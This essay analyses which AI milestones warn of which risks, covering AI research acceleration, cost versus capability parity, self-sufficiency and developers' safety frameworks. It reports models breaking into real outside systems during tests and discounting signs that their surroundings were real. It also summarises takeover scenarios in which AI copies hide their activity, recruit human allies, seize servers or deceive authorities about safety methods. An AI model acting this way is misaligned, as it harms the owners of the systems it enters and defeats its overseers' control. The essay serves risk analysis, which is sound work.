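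Cotra emphasises that the true figure could be much higher or lower than the estimate, but the estimate is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting. If that uplift applied to coding, the August formula would put the Automated Coder four months away.

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. They also gave dates for the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in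 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They used several methods to reach this forecast.

| What the method extrapolates | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
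| The growing uplift from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last row deserves the least weight. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. The February date therefore relies on a small group of simulations from a model whose forecast had just been seriously wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but couldn't reach strong conclusions. The other methods are less independent than they look, because several use data from the same company and none would have revealed an error in that data. The direction of the update is well supported, but the exact dates depend heavily on a single assessment whose best evidence is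 secret.

Anthropic has a safety threshold based on the same kind of measurement. Under its policy, AI counts as dramatically accelerating research once progress is twice as fast as before, if automation is a plausible cause. In documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

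### Would computing for experiments hold AI back?

An AI company can't test ideas without chips, however many researchers it has. Experiments use most of the computing that developers spend on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If AI multiplies research labour but the supply of chips stays the same, developers will have more ideas than they can test.

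How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing, for example by planning experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. The table shows how much faster research would become if labour grew but computing for experiments didn't, assuming both are equally important at the start. The calculation uses a standard economic formula with an *elasticity of substitution*, which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other.

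| Increase in research labour | Easy to substitute (elasticity 2) | Intermediate (elasticity 1) | Hard to substitute (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times as fast | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 2.0 |

In the last column, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could only double the pace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to try to find out which column is right. Labour and computing could replace each other fairly easily in one version of the analysis, but not in another that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

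The growth of computing also makes it harder to say how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI triples research labour and the company also triples its research computing, progress triples, but labour accounts for only 55% of the proportional increase. After allowing for such growth in computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. If he is right, the company has to keep buying chips faster than before, as well as releasing better models to its staff, to keep up the faster pace.

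Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if nobody added people or chips. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI contributes more to research, and that research produces still better algorithms. The process sustains itself if each round brings a bigger proportional improvement than the one before, which in their model requires

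r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms improve, in the long run, for each 1% increase in research effort. Algorithms and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point is e. The number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient is c, which is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

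Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually grown by less than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If staff at Anthropic had really become four times as productive by 2026, their productivity would have grown by 9% per point, compounded. Growth of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

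That calculation predates METR's assessment. A tenfold uplift seems to meet the condition if only labour is counted, but the condition concerns total research effort, which includes computing. If labour and computing are equally important, ten times the labour gives only 3.2 times the effort, or about 7% per point over the same 16 points. That figure is an average since early 2025, while the condition depends on what the latest models add. Cunningham and colleagues think each additional point is worth more than it used to be, so the current figure could be higher.

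METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout, and the acceleration might not have continued without them.

Even a strong acceleration might not last, because AI may improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can find improvements to only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it free cuts the total by only half, and then progress stops until AI can improve the other. The agents in METR's NanoGPT experiment behaved somewhat like this, improving quickly and then levelling off. Progress might also slow if good data runs short, or if further gains depend on algorithms that work well only with more training compute.

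In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors write that the evidence for these obstacles isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But the acceleration could be confined to a narrow range of skills. To speed up AI research, AI needs to be good at optimising code and running experiments, but not at tasks like phoning customers about missing receipts. Code optimisation and experiments are also easy to check automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one across all valuable work, although a narrow AI might discover better ways for AI to learn everything else.

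## Which milestone gives the best warning of which risk?

The right milestone to watch depends on which harm a forecaster is worried about. AI that speeds up research at one company, for example, may change the risks to everyone while prices and employment elsewhere stay the same. According to AI Impacts, AI that matches people at any cost matters for how people will react to it, and for whether it will use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. Job loss, very fast economic growth and an intelligence explosion, in which AI does legitimate research that leads to better and better AI, depend more on when AI can match people at the cost of human labor.

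AI Impacts didn't argue for this division in any detail. One way to test it is to ask how many times an AI would have to run to cause each harm.

### The number of runs and the budget

If one run costs c and a harm needs n runs, someone with a budget of B can cause it once

n × c ≤ B.

All figures in the table are invented.

| Who is paying, and for what | Runs needed (n) | Budget (B) | Most they can pay per run (B/n) |
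|---|---|---|---|
| A state, for one act of sabotage | 20 | $100 million | $5 million |
| A million firms, for a year of monthly accounts | 12 million | $4.8 billion | $400 |
| A criminal gang, for a fraud campaign | 100,000 | $1 million | $10 |

Suppose a run of each kind costs $1 million when AI can first do it, and the cost then falls tenfold a year. The state can act immediately, the firms have to wait 3.4 years and the gang has to wait five. If a run instead costs $100 at first, the firms don't have to wait either, and the gang waits one year. The choice between capability parity and cost parity therefore matters most if the first capable systems are very expensive to run.

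The number of runs makes no difference to the firms, because doubling the accounts also doubles the bookkeepers' pay they would save. A run only has to cost no more than the $400 a bookkeeper charges. This is cost parity, as AI Impacts says. The state's budget depends on how much it wants the result, not on anyone's wages, so capability parity is the better warning for the state.

The gang fits neither category. It can reinvest what it steals, so in the long run it can keep making attempts if they earn more on average than they cost. If one attempt in 1,000 brings in $10,000, each is worth $10 on average. A person who wants $40 an hour would make such attempts only if each took less than 15 minutes. Some crimes may therefore not happen until AI is much cheaper than a person, and cost parity would be too early a warning for them.

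Reliability matters less for many of these harms than for ordinary work, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The state in the table needs 20 runs because its AI succeeds only 5% of the time, a rate too low for ordinary work. But if a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the attacker may get only one chance, and then the AI's success rate matters a great deal.

### Harm that takes only a few runs

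In the summer of 2026, several developers' models got into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. Its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* says the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents. OpenAI's AI exploited Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet.

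*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from one of its own tests. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so a mistaken belief that nothing was real may not fully explain such behaviour.

These incidents support the first half of AI Impacts' division. They didn't require AI to be cheaper than a person or widely used, because the testers were already paying for the runs. The models needed only the ability to break in and a connection to the outside world. None of the four milestones covers this access, though one could call it a very small deployment.

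The number of runs still affects how often accidents happen. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100,000. A developer that tests it 1,000 times has a 1% chance of seeing this. If customers then run the model ten million times, it will happen about 100 times. Forecasters can use capability to predict when the first accident becomes possible, and cost and deployment to help predict how many will follow. The 2026 incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, so they don't show that a much larger harm would occur in as few runs.

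### Takeover by large numbers of copies

Some harms might need an enormous number of runs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would try. If training took 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, he estimates that the computing used for training could run 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

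The result depends heavily on running costs. With Cotra's central guess of 10^16 operations per second, the same calculation gives only three million copies. The next table shows how many copies someone could run nonstop for $1 billion a year, enough to rent about 46,000 H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each. The last row uses the price of $10,000 an hour from a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Operations per second for one copy | Cost of one copy per hour | Copies running all year |
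|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $0.25 | 460,000 |
| 10^16 | $25 | 4,600 |
| 4 × 10^18 | $10,000 | 11 |

The number of chips in the world also limits how many copies can run at once. Running 300 million copies would take about 30 million H100s at full speed if each copy needs 10^14 operations per second, but three billion if each needs 10^16. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said human-level machines could become enormously influential if the world had enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of billions of them.

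Counting copies alone can understate how much AI systems can do if they work faster than people. A million copies at ten times human speed can do as much thinking as ten million at human speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that each could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or physical processes might hold it back.

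Karnofsky expects companies to create most of the copies themselves, because it will be profitable. Cost parity and the number of chips would then be good early warnings. But he also considers a world in which people deliberately run only a few human-level AIs. In that world, a single AI might break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit some human allies and earn money to rent more computing power. It wouldn't have to pay for stolen computing, so breaking in would depend on its hacking skills, not its price. The later steps would still require enough chips for all the copies.

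Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could hide what they were doing or get human allies to rent property and servers for them. He also thinks competition among many companies and governments with AI would not protect people if all their AIs cooperated against humanity. His argument is much stronger on what a hostile population of AIs could do than on whether one would form, because he leaves aside why the AIs would want to take over.

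### Would the economy change first?

Cost parity gives the earliest useful warning of job losses, since most employers won't replace workers with something more expensive. Deployment shows whether the replacement is happening, which may be years later if firms have to reorganise. Faster growth depends on both cost parity and deployment, because a cheap machine adds little to output if hardly anyone uses it.

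Many forecasters have also used economic growth to time other risks. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that this is a mistake. He thinks they should instead try to predict the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this to happen gradually rather than on a single day.

The point of no return and faster economic growth may come from different advances in AI, and after different delays. Speeding up the world economy probably means automating many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than people and takes years of building and reorganising. By contrast, Kokotajlo imagines a single AI that secretly directs a political faction and costs $1 million a day. At $365 million a year, it would be far too expensive for doing an office worker's job, but a government or a large company could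 afford it.

A hostile AI might not need to seize power openly. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the AI's developers have used a faulty safety method, and the AI only has to help convince the authorities that the method works. Governments might also keep their best AI secret during a cold war, in which case it could affect the balance of power without affecting economic growth.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for power shifting long before economic growth speeds up. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't accelerate much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. It shows that such a shift can happen, but not that AI would cause one.

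Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects more economic warning. He thinks that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives, very powerful AI will have existed for years and transformed the economy. He predicts world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

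Even if Christiano is right, the warning could be short. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table below assumes that human output stays constant.

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth of total output since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | |
| 2 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
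| 3 | 11% | 7% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 300% | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and ordinary growth in human output would push it past double, so this economy satisfies Christiano's prediction. But AI's contribution to growth in year 2 would be easy to miss, and four years later output doubles within a single year. A government that waited for growth of 20% would have about two years left before that doubling.

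Output statistics can also understate AI's capabilities. If half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the same money still buys only twice as much, because the price of the other half hasn't changed. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* adds that governments might keep powerful AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine.

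Growth figures for 2025 and 2026 can't settle the dispute. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Part of this growth came from investment in data centres, which is spending on building AI rather than the value of the work AI does. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At these rates, the US wasn't in the middle of a four-year doubling, but both Kokotajlo and Christiano could have expected that. There is plenty of time for the doubling Christiano predicts if AI is still many years from being incredibly powerful, but there may not be enough if the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

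Other events of 2026 support Kokotajlo's narrower claim that important changes can happen before growth speeds up. While the economy grew at fairly ordinary rates, AI models got into outside systems, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. But AI companies' revenue did give some warning. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in combined annualised revenue in July. That is less than a thousandth of world output, so tripling it would be a huge change for the industry but would add less than 0.2 percentage points to world growth.

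Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better signal than GDP. He also considers the objection that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be dangerous, so growth should come before the danger. He replies that growth might not speed up until AI has automated about 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. Neither side has data on how many tasks AI would have to automate to cause one.

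### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra proposes a later milestone that is directly connected to human extinction. AI is *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person had died. It would need robots to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and to repair each other. She notes in Planned Obsolescence that an AI that could run a power station might still not survive if people had never let it run one.

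An AI that wanted to survive would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone. But it could take over the world earlier and make people do the remaining physical work, so self-sufficiency is too late a warning for a takeover. Extinction could also happen without self-sufficiency, since Kokotajlo mentions AIs that might cause a catastrophe without caring whether they survive it.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive by about 2031 and probably will by 2036. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* reports his median as 50 years and his probability that it never happens as 10% or 20%. They disagree mostly about robots and practical knowledge.

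Lee says today's humanoid robots can't match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force. He adds that a prototype may cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years ago he saw delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company that makes them is now much larger, but they still haven't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones.

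Durability matters even in a world without money, because a self-sufficient population of robots shrinks unless the average robot does at least as much work in its lifetime as it takes to build a replacement. Suppose that building a robot takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining and chipmaking. A robot that breaks for good after a week has worked at most 168 hours, so the population shrinks. One that works nonstop for a year provides 8,760 hours, enough to build eight more with time left for other work.

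Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does. She expects AI to learn physical tasks the way it learned intellectual ones, through broad training on many tasks at once. She also considers a path that wouldn't require humanoid robots, in which superhuman AI invents tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades.

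Lee's other main objection is that much of the knowledge needed to run an economy isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because demand for chips is so high, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

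The slow progress of self-driving cars supports Lee's view. Past forecasts that underestimated AI progress are weaker evidence for Cotra's view, because the biggest surprises were in mathematics and software. A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots would count against Lee's view, and a lack of progress in general-purpose robotics would make Cotra's ten-year forecast less likely to come true.

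A more useful warning might be the number of people it takes to keep the world's AI running, which Cotra guesses is currently tens of millions. If that fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. Lee thinks AI might be able to run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks even that would take tens of millions of people, because work such as mining and repairing cables happens all over the world. Nobody has yet mapped the whole supply chain to find the actual number.

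### Which milestones do AI companies act on?

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish rules for which safeguards to use when a model becomes dangerous, in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed. These rules have helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The table compares the triggers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind.

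| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Capability to help make chemical or biological weapons | Capability in biology, chemistry and hacking | Capability in weapons, hacking and manipulation |
| AI that acts against its developers' wishes | Capability, plus heavy reliance on the AI and access to sensitive assets | Capabilities still under study, such as undermining safeguards | Capability for stealth and awareness of its own situation |
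| Automated AI research | AI can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles in speed because of AI | AI is a superhuman researcher, or progress becomes five times as fast | Capability, judged partly by how much AI speeds up Google's own research |

The misuse triggers don't require AI to be cheap or widely used, which makes sense for harms that take only a few runs of a model to cause. Budgets still matter indirectly. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars to spend. OpenAI tracks a danger only if existing tools could not already cause the same harm, and it considers the harm's scale, who could cause it and at what cost.

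Anthropic's trigger for AI research is the only one in the table with an explicit cost ratio. AI Impacts linked an intelligence explosion to human cost, but a company in a race might spend several times a researcher's salary on an AI that does the same work. If the cost of a given level of performance falls fivefold a year, a trigger at five times the human cost comes a year before cost parity.

The triggers based on faster progress are easier to connect to the risk, but they come later. OpenAI calls its own trigger a "lagging indicator", because it is met only after research has been much faster for several months. A pure capability trigger can give more notice but is hard to judge. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but that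 this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

In these frameworks, deployment matters more for choosing safeguards than for setting thresholds. If a Google model reaches a critical level in AI research, Google has to show that it has reduced the risk enough before releasing the model or using it internally in a high-risk way. Google DeepMind (2025) had already extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. A rule that applied only to public releases wouldn't cover the period when a developer has a powerful model but hasn't yet sold it.

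OpenAI acted on a capability trigger before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level for hacking ability. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. The rating didn't depend on Astra's price or number of users.

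The same trigger gave no warning of the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. After the incident and the preliminary findings about Astra, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which now adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. OpenAI plans to revise its framework to give more weight to the environments in which models operate. Anthropic's sabotage trigger already includes what an AI has access to, but Anthropic's own tests showed that a model can also gain access by accident.
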